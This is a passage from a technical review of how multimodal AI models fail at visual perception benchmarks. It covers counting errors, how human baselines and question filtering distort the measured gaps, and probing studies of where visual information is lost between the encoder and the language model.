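Counting is the models' clearest weakness in HumanSightBench. GPT-6 Astra got 83.4% on fine-grained discrimination, which includes telling apart nearly identical items in a grid, but only 27.5% on counting, and no other model did better at counting. In an earlier set of eight models, every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions on all three tries. Counting has little effect on the overall score because only 131 of the 2,876 questions involve it, while 71% involve reading text or interpreting shapes and charts.

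Counting questions can be very different, though, and miscounting the legs of a puma is a more basic failure than miscounting 106 rings. The rings come from a HumanSightBench question in which the task is to count those whose color exactly matches a marked ring. GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. Santelmo and colleagues' benchmark has 21 questions about counting things in images, and the best model got 57.1% of them right.

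Other errors in HumanSightBench resemble those of older models. A speech bubble in one picture contains the misspelled word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra, Seed-Evolving, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K2.6 all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. As with the altered animals, they gave the expected answer instead of the one in the picture. In another picture, a little fox faces the viewer but looks to the left. All four models answered on every try that it was looking at the viewer.

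Chen and colleagues attribute the BabyVision errors to models turning what they see into words. Exact curves and positions are hard to describe, so a model that reasons from its own description loses some of that detail. In one puzzle, winding lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the path of each line in words, apparently switched to another line at a crossing, and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. A person would follow each line with their eyes.

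This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Chen and colleagues infer it from the models' written reasoning, but a multimodal language model can still use the image vectors as it writes each word. The written description may result from an earlier mistake in using those vectors rather than cause the mistake.

They also gave 280 of the questions to three image generators, which could draw the answer on the picture instead of putting it into words. The best one, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three solved any mazes. The scores would likely be higher if putting answers into words were the main obstacle. However, the image generators are different models from the ones that wrote answers, so the test can't rule that explanation out.

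Of 8,573 failed attempts in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, 53% came from misjudging something visible, such as which way a person faces or how wide a gap is, even though reviewers had rejected questions that only test eyesight. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture does not show, and 5% from drawing a wrong conclusion from correct facts. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of those failures had the same cause.

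Individual models still differ widely. On tasks about what is physically within reach, GPT-6 Astra scored 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, although GPT-6 Astra was nine points ahead overall.

### Which people, and how much time they had

BabyVision's figure of 94.1% comes from 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, who each completed the whole benchmark. Other adults might score differently, but how to interpret the children's results is a larger question.

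Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group, all from one school. The children had 45 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, a chart of the results shows roughly these scores:

| Group | Score on the 20 questions |
|---|---|
| Twelve-year-olds | 88 |
| Six-year-olds | 65 |
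| Gemini 3 Pro | 45 |
| Three-year-olds | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 |

The three-year-olds tested got more than half of the tasks wrong, although Chen and colleagues write that even children of that age can solve such tasks "effortlessly". Some of the children may have misunderstood a question or lost interest, so their scores may be a poor measure of their eyesight.

Each of the 20 questions is worth five points, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the three-year-olds is about one question. The 20-point gap to the six-year-olds is harder to attribute to chance, but the small sample makes it imprecise. These questions were also harder for the models than the full benchmark, on which GPT-5.2 got 34.4%, so comparing a child's score on the short version with an adult's on the full one would be misleading.

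Time also matters, as it did when people counted the legs of altered animals. HumanSightBench gives its reviewers 60 seconds per question and lets them zoom into the image. At that limit, the three people who checked the question about the rings would each have had to count 106 rings at nearly two per second while ignoring the other colors. Su and colleagues say that they simplify or remove questions that need extensive counting, so it is odd that this one stayed in.

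### Keeping only the questions people solve

HumanSightBench doesn't report a human score. Su and colleagues call its questions "human-easy by construction" because a question normally enters the benchmark only if all three reviewers answer it correctly. If one reviewer makes a mistake on a sound question, that question can still be included after another review.

A filter like this raises the human score. Suppose people always answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly and have a 50% chance on each of the other 200, so they average 90%. If the filter keeps only the questions that three people all answer correctly, it will keep the 800 easy questions and about 25 of the harder ones. A fourth person would get about 812 of those 825 right, or 98.5%, because the filter removed most of the harder questions.

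Selecting questions this way is fine if the aim is to find things that are easy for people and hard for models, but it makes a human score of almost 100% unsurprising. To measure how well people do on the final benchmark, researchers have to test people who did not help choose the questions.

Humanity's Sixth Sense reports a human score but also filters its tasks heavily. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of review cut these to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Most of the rejected tasks either tested only eyesight or had an ambiguous question or answer.

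Twenty annotators then answered the 522 remaining tasks under the same conditions as the models and got 93.1% right. These figures imply one answer per task and 36 wrong answers. The annotators said they were unsure about 63 tasks but got 54 of those right. People made mistakes even though reviewers had unanimously approved every question, and they would presumably make some on HumanSightBench too.

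Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, also found people far ahead, at 96.5% against averages below 50% for the best models.

### Dropping the questions that models solve

After the five checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well. This keeps a benchmark useful for comparing strong models, but it also widens the measured gap between models and people.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and people answer 950, a gap of five points. Researchers then drop 800 of the questions that the model got right. It gets 100 of the remaining 200 right, so its score falls from 90% to 50%. If people still get 95% of those 200 right, the gap is now 45 points, although the model has not changed.

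A second model that also solves 900 of the 1,000 questions, but whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, would still get about 90% of the remaining 200 right. The benchmark would then show a 40-point difference between two equally good models. Real models share many errors, so the actual difference would be smaller, but the ranking can depend on which models the researchers used to select the questions.

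Su and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not say which models they used, how often a model had to be right for them to drop a question, or how many questions they dropped. GPT-5.6 Sol is nine points behind GLM-5.3-Flash on HumanSightBench but three points ahead on Humanity's Sixth Sense. That could be because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the screening models and GLM-5.3-Flash was not, or because the tasks differ. Either way, GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% does not mean it fails on a third of the visual questions people ask in everyday life.

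Santelmo and colleagues' questions went through a similar selection from the start, because students looked for questions that chatbots got wrong. Even so, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models from OpenAI and Google in October 2025, averaged 37.8% and 36.0% on the image questions. One reason they did not score lower is that a student may submit a question after seeing a model fail it once, even if the model solves it two times out of three.

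The later models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 58.7% and 66.9%. Part of the gain is probably real progress, but some improvement would be likely even if the newer models were no better overall, because the students had not looked for these models' mistakes. Santelmo and colleagues warn that their questions may be biased toward the weaknesses of the two models the students were trying to beat. They also had no human baseline, so it is unclear how easy the questions are for people.

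Other benchmarks select for model failure less directly. Tong and colleagues chose MMVP's photos because one CLIP model confused them. Su and colleagues describe *PerceptionBench* (2026) as a set of small questions, each testing one visual skill, which its developers chose by analyzing models' errors on other benchmarks.

By contrast, the published procedures for BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense don't include a step that removes questions because a model solved them. Their gaps of 44 and 40 points at launch are therefore easier to interpret, though the researchers still chose kinds of task they expected models to struggle with.

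### Counting the best of several tries

Giving a model several tries usually raises its score. If a model has probability $p$ of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of getting at least one of $k$ tries right is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 40% of the time on each try would solve 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the questions under this rule. The question about the fox offers five directions, so a model that guesses at random each time would be right at least once in three tries 49% of the time.

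Real tries are not independent, because a model that misreads a picture once will often misread it the same way again. Santelmo and colleagues report both kinds of score for four tries at each of their image questions:

| Model | Average over four tries | Right at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.3 | 58.1 |
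| Qwen3.5-35B | 47.1 | 69.8 |

Extra tries raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 19 points to 83.7%, moving it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the tries had been independent and the chance of success the same on every question, it would have reached 98%. The small Qwen3.5-35B went from one point behind its much larger relative to 12 points ahead, presumably because its answers varied more from one try to the next. With only 43 questions, Gemini 3 Flash's seven-point lead amounts to three questions.

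The average score is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot a question once, while the best-of-several score is more useful for finding out whether a model can ever solve a question.

GPT-6 Astra's average on HumanSightBench must lie between 21.9%, if it got each question it solved right on only one try, and 65.6%, if it got them right on every try. Across Santelmo and colleagues' models, counting the best of four tries raised scores by 7 to 23 points, so Astra's average is probably in the fifties.

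A question counts as easy for people only if all three are right, while a model needs only one success in three. This favors the models, but dropping the questions they solve makes them look worse. Without the screening details, it is unclear which effect is larger.

### Image size and automatic grading

Shrinking an image can remove small details. Su and colleagues shrank or otherwise resized the images for some models, including Qwen3.8-Max and Seed-Evolving (made by their employer, ByteDance), but used the original size for others, including GPT-6 Astra. The 1.7-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Max may therefore not reflect a difference in perception. The human reviewers always had the full image and could enlarge it.

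For video, the equivalent problem is how many frames the model receives. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra's score on video tasks rose by 17.9 points when researchers increased the limit from 10 frames to 500. With the lower limit, the gap between the model and people would have looked much wider.

Open-ended answers also need a grader, and in all four new benchmarks the grader is another language model. Researchers have checked this in different ways:

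- Chen and colleagues found that their grader, Qwen3-Max, agreed with people every time on BabyVision.
- Santelmo and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's grades with their own on more than 100 responses. On written answers it was right 96.6% of the time, and it did not favor Google's models.
- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* describes a comparison of three graders from different companies, which agreed on more than 95% of answers. The strictest one gave scores 2.4 points lower on average. The main grader, Claude Opus 5, did not favor its own answers.
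- Su and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 and do not report checking its grades by hand.

Errors at this rate have little effect on the total. If a grader rejects 3.4% of right answers and accepts 3.4% of wrong ones, a true score of 65% comes out as 64%. Grading errors can change the order of two models with similar scores, but a gap of 40 points would have to come from something else, such as the selection of questions.

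### How the benchmarks compare

LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard lists Kimi K2.6 first of four models with 68.5%, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% in January. The increase closes about two fifths of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and adults. It is unclear whether Kimi K2.6 had access to tools, such as software for enlarging part of an image, which can raise scores. The leaderboard also covers few models, and stronger ones might well do better on BabyVision, since GPT-6 Astra scored 23 points higher than Kimi K2.6 on HumanSightBench.

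Chen and colleagues also collected 1,400 similar puzzles for training. If developers train models on puzzles like these, BabyVision scores could rise faster than the models' ability to follow lines or compare shapes in ordinary pictures.

The table gives percentage scores for the main benchmarks. Each row uses its own scoring rule, so human and model scores can be compared within a row, but the gaps between them can be compared only roughly across rows. The later scores are the highest in the listed sources, and newer models may do better.

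| Benchmark | People | At launch | Later score | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group score | 85.5 | 14.5 (VinVL, 2022) | 76.7 (Qwen3.6-27B) | Thrush and colleagues; Ramos and colleagues |
| SugarCrepe, average | 97 to 100, depending on question type | 72.9 (CLIP) | 94.5 (Qwen3-VL-2B) | Hsieh and colleagues; Udandarao and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
| POPE, accuracy on the adversarial set | about 89 (estimate) | 74.4 (InstructBLIP, 2023) | 87.6 (Qwen3-VL-2B) | Li and colleagues; Neuhaus and Hein; Ding and Zhang |
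| MMVP, pairs | 91.4 to 95.7 | 38.7 (GPT-4V, 2023) | 77.3 (GPT-5) | Tong and colleagues; Park and colleagues |
| BLINK | 94.6 | 51.3 (GPT-4V, 2024) | 79.5 (Seed2.0 Pro) | Fu and colleagues; *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| BlindTest | 100 (expected, not measured) | 77.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 98.6 (Seed2.0 Pro) | Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues; *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| Do You See Me | 96.5 | below 50 (2025) | | Kanade and Ganu |
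| BabyVision | 94.1 | 49.7 (Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026) | 68.5 (Kimi K2.6) | Chen and colleagues; LLM Stats |
| Blind-Spots-Bench, image questions | not measured | 66.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026) | | Santelmo and colleagues |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1 | 53.6 (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* |
| HumanSightBench, best of three tries | not measured | 65.6 (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | | Su and colleagues |

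## Where the visual information gets lost inside the model

More than half of the failed attempts on Humanity's Sixth Sense came from misjudging something visible, but such a tally doesn't show where in the model the judgment went wrong. Let $Y$ be the detail that a question asks about, such as which way a dog faces, and let $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ be the vectors that leave the vision encoder, the connector and the language model. Each stage learns about the image only from the stage before it, so

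$$I(Y;Z_1)\ \ge\ I(Y;Z_2)\ \ge\ I(Y;Z_3),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the encoder drops the dog's direction, the language model can only guess it.

Researchers therefore look for the loss by applying a probe after each stage. A simple probe measures how easily a detail can be read out, not mutual information. Readout can become easier from one stage to the next, even though the information can't increase. For example, the pixels of a 224 × 224 photo contain everything the photo shows, but no simple formula can tell which way a dog is facing from those 150,528 numbers. A probe complex enough to do so would itself be a vision encoder.

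*Response Wide Shut?* probes two older models at several stages, here on everyday photos from the Pascal VOC collection (accuracy in percent):

| | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Probe after the connector | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Probe on the language model's response vectors | 57.6 | 95.0 |
| The model's written answer | 38.0 | 70.0 |

The two models lose accuracy in different places, according to *Response Wide Shut?* (2025). BLIP-2 loses 41 points inside the language model. InstructBLIP loses nearly nothing there, but it loses 25 points when it turns the language model's vectors into text. Corrupting the photos lowered the accuracy of the encoder probes by about three points and changed the accuracy of the written answers by at most half a point, so image quality did not limit the answers.

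### What the vision encoder drops

The same paper attributes poor counting and confusion between closely related categories to the language model, but not errors about how things are arranged. It found that the encoders themselves capture arrangement poorly.

Information about tangled lines also gets lost early, in the encoder. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) used a probe to test whether an encoder's vectors preserve which parts of a path are connected. The probe's accuracy fell when one or two other paths ran nearby. Larger encoders in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL families did little better than smaller ones and degraded in the same way. But BlindTest's probes were almost perfect on drawings with only two lines, so an encoder can apparently represent two lines well enough and still fail to preserve the path of one line among several.

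*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) shows how to check whether a low probe score is better than chance. The paper probes 14 encoders with frozen weights, including CLIP, DINOv2, a network trained to estimate depth, and the encoders of ten open-weight multimodal models. If 60% of the right answers are "left", a probe can score 60% by always answering "left". The researchers therefore retrained each probe 1,000 times, reshuffling the answers each time. A real score counts as notable only if it beats 95% of the scores from shuffled answers.

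An encoder can still pass this check by luck. If the vectors held nothing relevant to a task, and the 14 encoders' results were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one encoder would pass. The researchers say they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The opposite error is to conclude that a detail is absent because a probe misses it. These probes average an encoder's patch vectors, which can erase information that the separate vectors hold. Suppose each patch vector has four entries, for red, blue, left and right:

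| Scene | First patch | Second patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube left, blue cube right | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Blue cube left, red cube right | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |

The scenes have identical averages, so no probe on the averages could tell them apart, even though the patch vectors differ and a language model receives each one separately. Real patch vectors mix information from different patches more than these do, and BlindTest's probes succeeded on averaged vectors. Still, a finding that an encoder lacks information about arrangement depends heavily on how the probe combines the patch vectors.

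Overall shape may be another weakness of vision networks. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks in a study published in the journal *iScience*. The Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz described it in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in three ways:

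- Black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Patches of texture, such as fur, had no recognizable outline.
- Pictures filled with many small copies of an object kept the inner details but destroyed the overall shape.

No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette alone identified the object. Südostschweiz describes them as image-recognition programs, so their weakness presumably arises without a language model. But a network trained to label photos may fail on silhouettes because its final readout was never trained on them, even if its vectors contain the outline. The results also cover only one kind of shape information. Internal contours and shading convey shape too, as *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out, and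 many earlier tests used only the outer contour.

Encoders are much better at telling apart things that have different names. In tests by Yu and colleagues, encoders with contrastive training produced image vectors that separated subordinate categories, such as bird species, better than those from encoders trained to generate text or reconstruct images. Yet CLIP's contrastive training was the suspected cause of the failures on MMVP. Both results make sense if captions determine what an encoder learns, because a caption is much more likely to name a bird's species than the direction it faces.

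Yu and colleagues found that aligning image vectors with captions can also make the vectors worse at separating categories when the captions are at the wrong level of detail. If photos of a sparrow and a finch are both captioned "a small bird", for instance, training pulls their vectors toward the same text vector.

### The connector loses little, at least when it keeps every patch

A connector like the original LLaVA's cannot lose anything in principle. CLIP's patch vectors have 1,024 numbers and the word vectors of the language model Vicuna-7B have 4,096, so the matrix $W$ maps each patch vector into a larger space. Unless some columns of $W$ are combinations of others, the original vectors are exactly recoverable from the connector's output $H=WZ$:

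$$Z=(W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}H.$$

Measurements also suggest that little is lost at the connector. Probe accuracy on BlindTest did not drop noticeably between encoder and connector, and accuracy on the probe for a fifth leg dropped about four points. The Pascal VOC probe still scored 99.0% after BLIP-2's connector, which outputs only 32 vectors. That result is weak evidence about small details, because the main object in a photo should survive much stronger compression than the gap between two circles.

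A connector can still deliver the information in a form that the language model has not learned to use. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested this by replacing the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with a stronger one, DFN-CLIP. They measured accuracy at recognizing closely related categories and at answering general questions about images. When the connector was not first trained on captions, the new encoder raised the category score by 2.8 points and lowered the general score by 2.5. With that training, the scores rose by 4.5 and 1.2 points, respectively.

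Passing on too many vectors may also be a problem. *SemVink* (2025) studies illusions in which a large hidden shape emerges when a person steps back or squints. Models could find the hidden content once the image was shrunk. In one comparison, they succeeded when the redundant part of the image took up 6 or 10 consecutive vectors and failed when it took up 666. The paper attributes the failure to attention going to repeated background details instead of the overall structure. The experiment doesn't show which stage is responsible, because shrinking an image also changes what the encoder computes from it.

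### Comparing the whole model with its own encoder

If a model answers worse than a simple readout of its own vision encoder, the encoder can't be the only problem. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on six tasks. Several of them, including depth estimation and finding corresponding points, are similar to tasks in BLINK, which came from a different team.

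For a correspondence question like BLINK's, the whole model receives both images and answers with a letter. The direct readout instead compares the vision encoder's vectors at the reference point (REF) with those at each of the four options and picks the most similar. On such tasks, the whole models did much worse than their encoders, scoring near chance, and their answers resembled those of text-only baselines.

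Fu, Bonnen and colleagues then tested three explanations on open models:

1. The language model might gradually destroy the visual information. Probes at every layer reached about the same accuracy as the vision encoder, so it did not.
2. The prompt might be badly worded. Instead of trying many wordings, the researchers trained 1, 5 or 10 extra vectors to place before the prompt, which amounts to searching for the best possible instruction. Accuracy improved a little, and the gains tapered off after one to five vectors.
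3. The language model might fail to use what it receives. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. Training the language model gave the largest improvement. It also did most to reduce the preference for certain answer letters and to direct attention to the relevant parts of the image.

They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. The fine-tuning result is weaker support for this than it seems, because the language model has the most weights. Vicuna-7B has 7 billion, more than a thousand times as many as LLaVA's original connector matrix. Training the largest part would probably help most even if the fault lay elsewhere, since it can learn to compensate for weaknesses in the others. The stronger evidence is that probes could still recover the visual information at every layer while the model's answers stayed near chance.

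Models show a similar but smaller gap when recognizing species and breeds. Ghosh and colleagues gave 15 multimodal language models photos of flowers, pets, food and ImageNet's everyday objects, with five possible names for each photo. They ran the same test on the CLIP-type models that supply the vision encoders. Molmo, an open model, got 68.4% right, while its vision encoder, paired with CLIP's text encoder, got 86.7%. The best model, Qwen2-VL, was only 4.6 points behind its encoder.

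Here the language model probably hadn't learned which image vectors go with which name. It can't have lacked the words, because the names were among the options. CLIP had seen far more labelled photos than a multimodal model usually sees during connector training. Training the language model along with the connector on captions, instead of the connector alone, added 5.5 points, which fits this explanation.

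Replacing Vicuna with the newer Qwen2-7B added about 7.5 points, both for recognizing categories and for general questions. So a better language model helps, but *Response Wide Shut?* found that a larger one did not remove the losses it had measured. One study changed the language model's quality and the other its size, and they also tested different models.

Yu and colleagues conclude from their tests that failures on fine-grained categories come from flaws in the visual representations, flaws in the link from image to words, and missing knowledge, in proportions that vary with the subject. For remote-sensing images, the vectors separated the categories well enough, and the main difficulty was understanding what the categories meant. Misleading text in a question could also override the visual evidence more easily than damage to the image could, as one would expect of a language prior.

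### Details with and without a name

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues left open why a language model would fail to use information it has. *VLMs Need Words* proposes that models turn what they see into words and reason with those. This works for a bicycle pedal but not for the spot where two tubes of the frame meet, because that spot has no common name.

The paper tests the idea with correspondence questions in three settings, each split into things with and without a familiar name:

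- **Points on objects.** The questions use SPair-71k, a collection of image pairs with matching points marked. The researchers sorted the points by hand into 11,362 questions about well-known parts, such as a seat, and 11,792 about places without a clear name.
- **Shapes.** Ten common shapes, such as a star or a circle, stand against "squiggles" that a program makes by drawing a smooth curve through random points.
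- **Faces.** Celebrities that the model can name stand against people who don't exist. An image generator produced four new pictures of every person, so that both groups have the same artifacts. All of them are East Asian men, which stops a model from matching faces by sex or ethnicity alone.

The researchers measured three things. For the direct answer, the model has to output a letter immediately. With chain of thought, it reasons in writing first. The probe compares the vectors for a 30 × 30-pixel square around each marked point. If $a_1,a_2,\dots$ are the vectors at REF and $b_1,b_2,\dots$ those at one of the options, the score of that option is

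$$S=\sum_i \max_j\ \text{sim}(a_i,b_j).$$

The formula matches each REF vector to its closest vector in each option, adds up the similarities, and picks the option with the highest total. Unlike the probes in BlindTest, it has no weights to train.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were (accuracy in percent, chance 25%):

| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
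| Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

On squiggles, the probe was 29 points more accurate than the direct answer, and reasoning in writing lowered the model's accuracy by 19 points because its descriptions were vague or wrong. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, described one squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top and chose a wrong option that had the same feature. On a photo of a car, it described two of the four points as lying on top of the rear window, although one was at the bottom, and picked the wrong point.

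The shape results support the naming account most strongly. Unfamiliarity lowered scores by 43 points in direct answers but by only 14 in the probe, so most of the drop arises after the vectors have formed. For points on objects, the drops were 13.5 and 7.

The face results fit the paper's explanation less well. Qwen3-VL-8B did 18.2 points worse on unknown faces than on celebrities, and the probe did 18.7 points worse. The whole disadvantage is therefore already present in the vectors, so a missing name in the language model isn't needed to explain it. Perhaps the encoder learned to separate famous faces because its training captions named them. In that case names would still matter, but at an earlier stage than the paper proposes.

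### Reading the vectors as words

To test whether a model attaches names to parts of an image, the researchers used the logit lens. A language model multiplies its last layer's vector by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, including those from image patches, to show which word each vector is closest to.

For a patch of a star, Gemma3-12B's vectors gave unrelated words such as "and" and "in" up to about layer 30. They gave "triangle" and "pointed" over the next three layers, "star" at layer 34, and later "five", presumably for the star's five points. For a patch of a squiggle, they gave "legs".

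The paper turns this into a number. For two objects $A$ and $B$, collect the sets of words $W_A$ and $W_B$ that their patches produce and compute the Jaccard distance

$$D=1-\frac{|W_A\cap W_B|}{|W_A\cup W_B|}.$$

If a star gives {"star", "pointed", "five"} and a circle gives {"circle", "round", "five"}, they share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. Two objects with the same words have distance 0. *VLMs Need Words* found larger distances between familiar shapes than between squiggles, and the same pattern for faces, from layer 4 onward in both models it tested.

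In Gemma3-12B, the difference between layers 4 and 30 can't be about names, since the words at those layers are meaningless. Familiar shapes probably just have vectors that differ more from each other. Only the later layers are relevant to the naming account, and even there the distance shows that names accompany success, not that they cause it.

### Teaching names and teaching the task

A more direct test is to give the squiggles names. The researchers trained two small models on pictures with one or two shapes, using questions such as "What is this shape called?" The models never practised matching shapes between images, which was the test (direct answers, accuracy in percent):

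| Names taught | Example | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | "John" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary objects | "anchor" | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| Probe before the training | | 74.2 | 91.7 |

Every set of names helped, even meaningless strings. Afterwards, Qwen3-VL-2B identified both the reference and option D as a stack of bricks, so it answered D. The best kind of name differed between the models, which the researchers tentatively link to the number of tokens in each name.

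This experiment changes one thing and measures the effect, so it is better evidence than the logit lens. But naming practice also taught the models to tell the ten squiggles apart, and the probe's accuracy rose after the training. Some of the gain may therefore come from more distinct vectors rather than from having a word for each squiggle.

Names also turn out to be unnecessary. The researchers trained the same two models on the matching task itself, with 1,000 image pairs of squiggles drawn through 30 points, and tested them on things they had not seen (direct answers, before → after):

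| Test | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| New squiggles, 30 points | 28.8 → 98.7 | 31.9 → 98.7 |
| New squiggles, 100 points | 28.7 → 61.4 | 27.0 → 63.2 |
| Mazes on a grid of size 5 | 28.6 → 90.5 | 31.9 → 99.3 |
| Mazes on a grid of size 10 | 24.0 → 62.8 | 28.0 → 81.1 |
| Unknown faces | 41.1 → 60.4 | 32.4 → 38.8 |
| Named points on objects | 36.6 → 52.3 | 26.1 → 35.5 |
| Unnamed points on objects | 32.4 → 38.1 | 25.7 → 27.8 |

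A model that had only memorized labels for its training shapes would have had no label for a maze. The trained Qwen3-VL-2B also had a smaller Jaccard distance between shapes than the version that learned ordinary names, although it matched them more accurately (98.7% versus 86.0%). The researchers conclude that it had learned to compare shapes visually, and that the reliance on names comes from ordinary training and is not required by the architecture.

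The last two rows of the table complicate this. Qwen3-VL-2B gained 15.7 points where the locations to match had names and 5.7 where they didn't, and Gemma3-4B shows the same imbalance. If training had taught a general skill of comparing images without words, the models should have improved at least as much on the unnamed locations. Most of the improvement that carried over to real photos still seems to depend on names, or on whatever makes named parts easier to match.

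### How much a successful probe proves

*VLMs Need Words* gives its probe the exact position of every marked point and the right formula for comparing them, while the model has to find the marks in the picture, read their letters, and work out what to compare. Qwen3-VL-8B did all of this almost perfectly with the familiar shapes, so trouble finding the marks can't explain its 57.1% on squiggles. It may explain a lot for weaker models. Gemma3-4B scored at chance even on named points, which suggests trouble with the format or the task rather than a missing name.

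The reported probe accuracy is also that of the best layer in the language model, chosen after the fact. For the points on objects, with 11,792 questions, the standard error of a score near 62% is about 0.45 percentage points. Choosing the best of, say, 36 layers would therefore inflate the result by only about one percentage point by chance, compared with a gap of 13.7. The more serious issue is that the best layer shows only that the information was easy to read at some layer, while the answer depends on the final layers.

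In Gemma3-4B, the probe's accuracy on squiggles the model had learned to name fell sharply after layer 4 and recovered at layer 19. The same happened with familiar shapes. By the inequality at the start of this section, information present at layer 19 must have been present in the layers before it, in a form this probe could not read. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a detail is gone, though the language model may also have difficulty reading it.

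On the art-style test, the probe did about as well as the model. The model sees a painting and has to find another by the same painter among four. When Qwen3-VL-8B could name the painters, it got 73.0% right with chain of thought, and the probe got 68.2%. When it couldn't, it got 47.8% right answering directly, and the probe got 51.2%. Style is spread across a whole painting, so comparing patches one by one may be the wrong way to detect it. The vectors of little-known paintings may also contain less information about style. A trained probe might settle this.

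Changing a model's input or attention and seeing how its answer changes avoids some of these problems, because the model has to produce the answer itself. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) uses the attention in a model's deep layers to locate the part of the image that holds the evidence, then masks the image so that this part stands out. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without additional training. In the cases that improved, the models had already located the evidence and could use it, but did not give it enough weight.

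A capable language model can also make up for a weak encoder, so a right answer doesn't prove that the encoder did well. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), studied three models built on CLIP by switching off parts of their attention. They found that CLIP's vectors already contain meaning that the language model can read directly, despite CLIP's known weaknesses. They also found that when the vectors are poor, the language model can compensate by enriching them itself.

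Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models with public weights, since outside researchers can't probe the internal vectors of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the gap on unnamed points shrank from 18.0 percentage points at 2 billion parameters to 13.7 at 8 billion, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 61%. If that trend continues, the largest models may lose much less visual information in the language model, and a larger share of their remaining errors would come from the encoder.

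### Which failures each explanation covers

The idea that models struggle to match things they can't name fits BLINK's correspondence tasks well. A spot on a brick wall has no name, and GPT-4V tried to describe the colored square under each point in words before choosing the wrong one.

This explanation fits BlindTest less well. "Overlap", "two crossings", "four" and "five" are all ordinary expressions, yet small models failed on overlapping circles and on counting rectangles while probes succeeded. These questions require measuring something in the image and attaching the right word to the result. The failures are closer to the broader finding in *Hidden in plain sight*, that the language model doesn't use the visual information it has, and training on the task is the likelier remedy.

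The name "puma" is part of the problem with the five-legged puma, because it suggests four legs. Removing the backgrounds from that benchmark's images made the subjects harder to recognize and more than doubled accuracy, whereas on matching tasks accuracy fell when the shapes were unfamiliar. Names help models judge whether two things are the same but mislead them about how one thing differs from others of its kind.

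There are two competing explanations for why models fail on BabyVision's tangled lines. BabyVision attributes the failures to the translation of images into words, while the path-following probes show connections weakening in the encoder when other lines run close by. One way to test these explanations is to spread the lines apart while keeping the number of lines and crossings the same. This should help a model if the encoder is at fault, but much less if the translation into words is, because a winding line is just as hard to describe when its neighbors are farther away.

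## Perception or reasoning: what thinking longer, zooming in and extra training change

Outside researchers can't probe the vectors of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, but they can test whether these models answer better with help, such as the accurate written descriptions that Ding and colleagues used.

### Three explanations and their predictions

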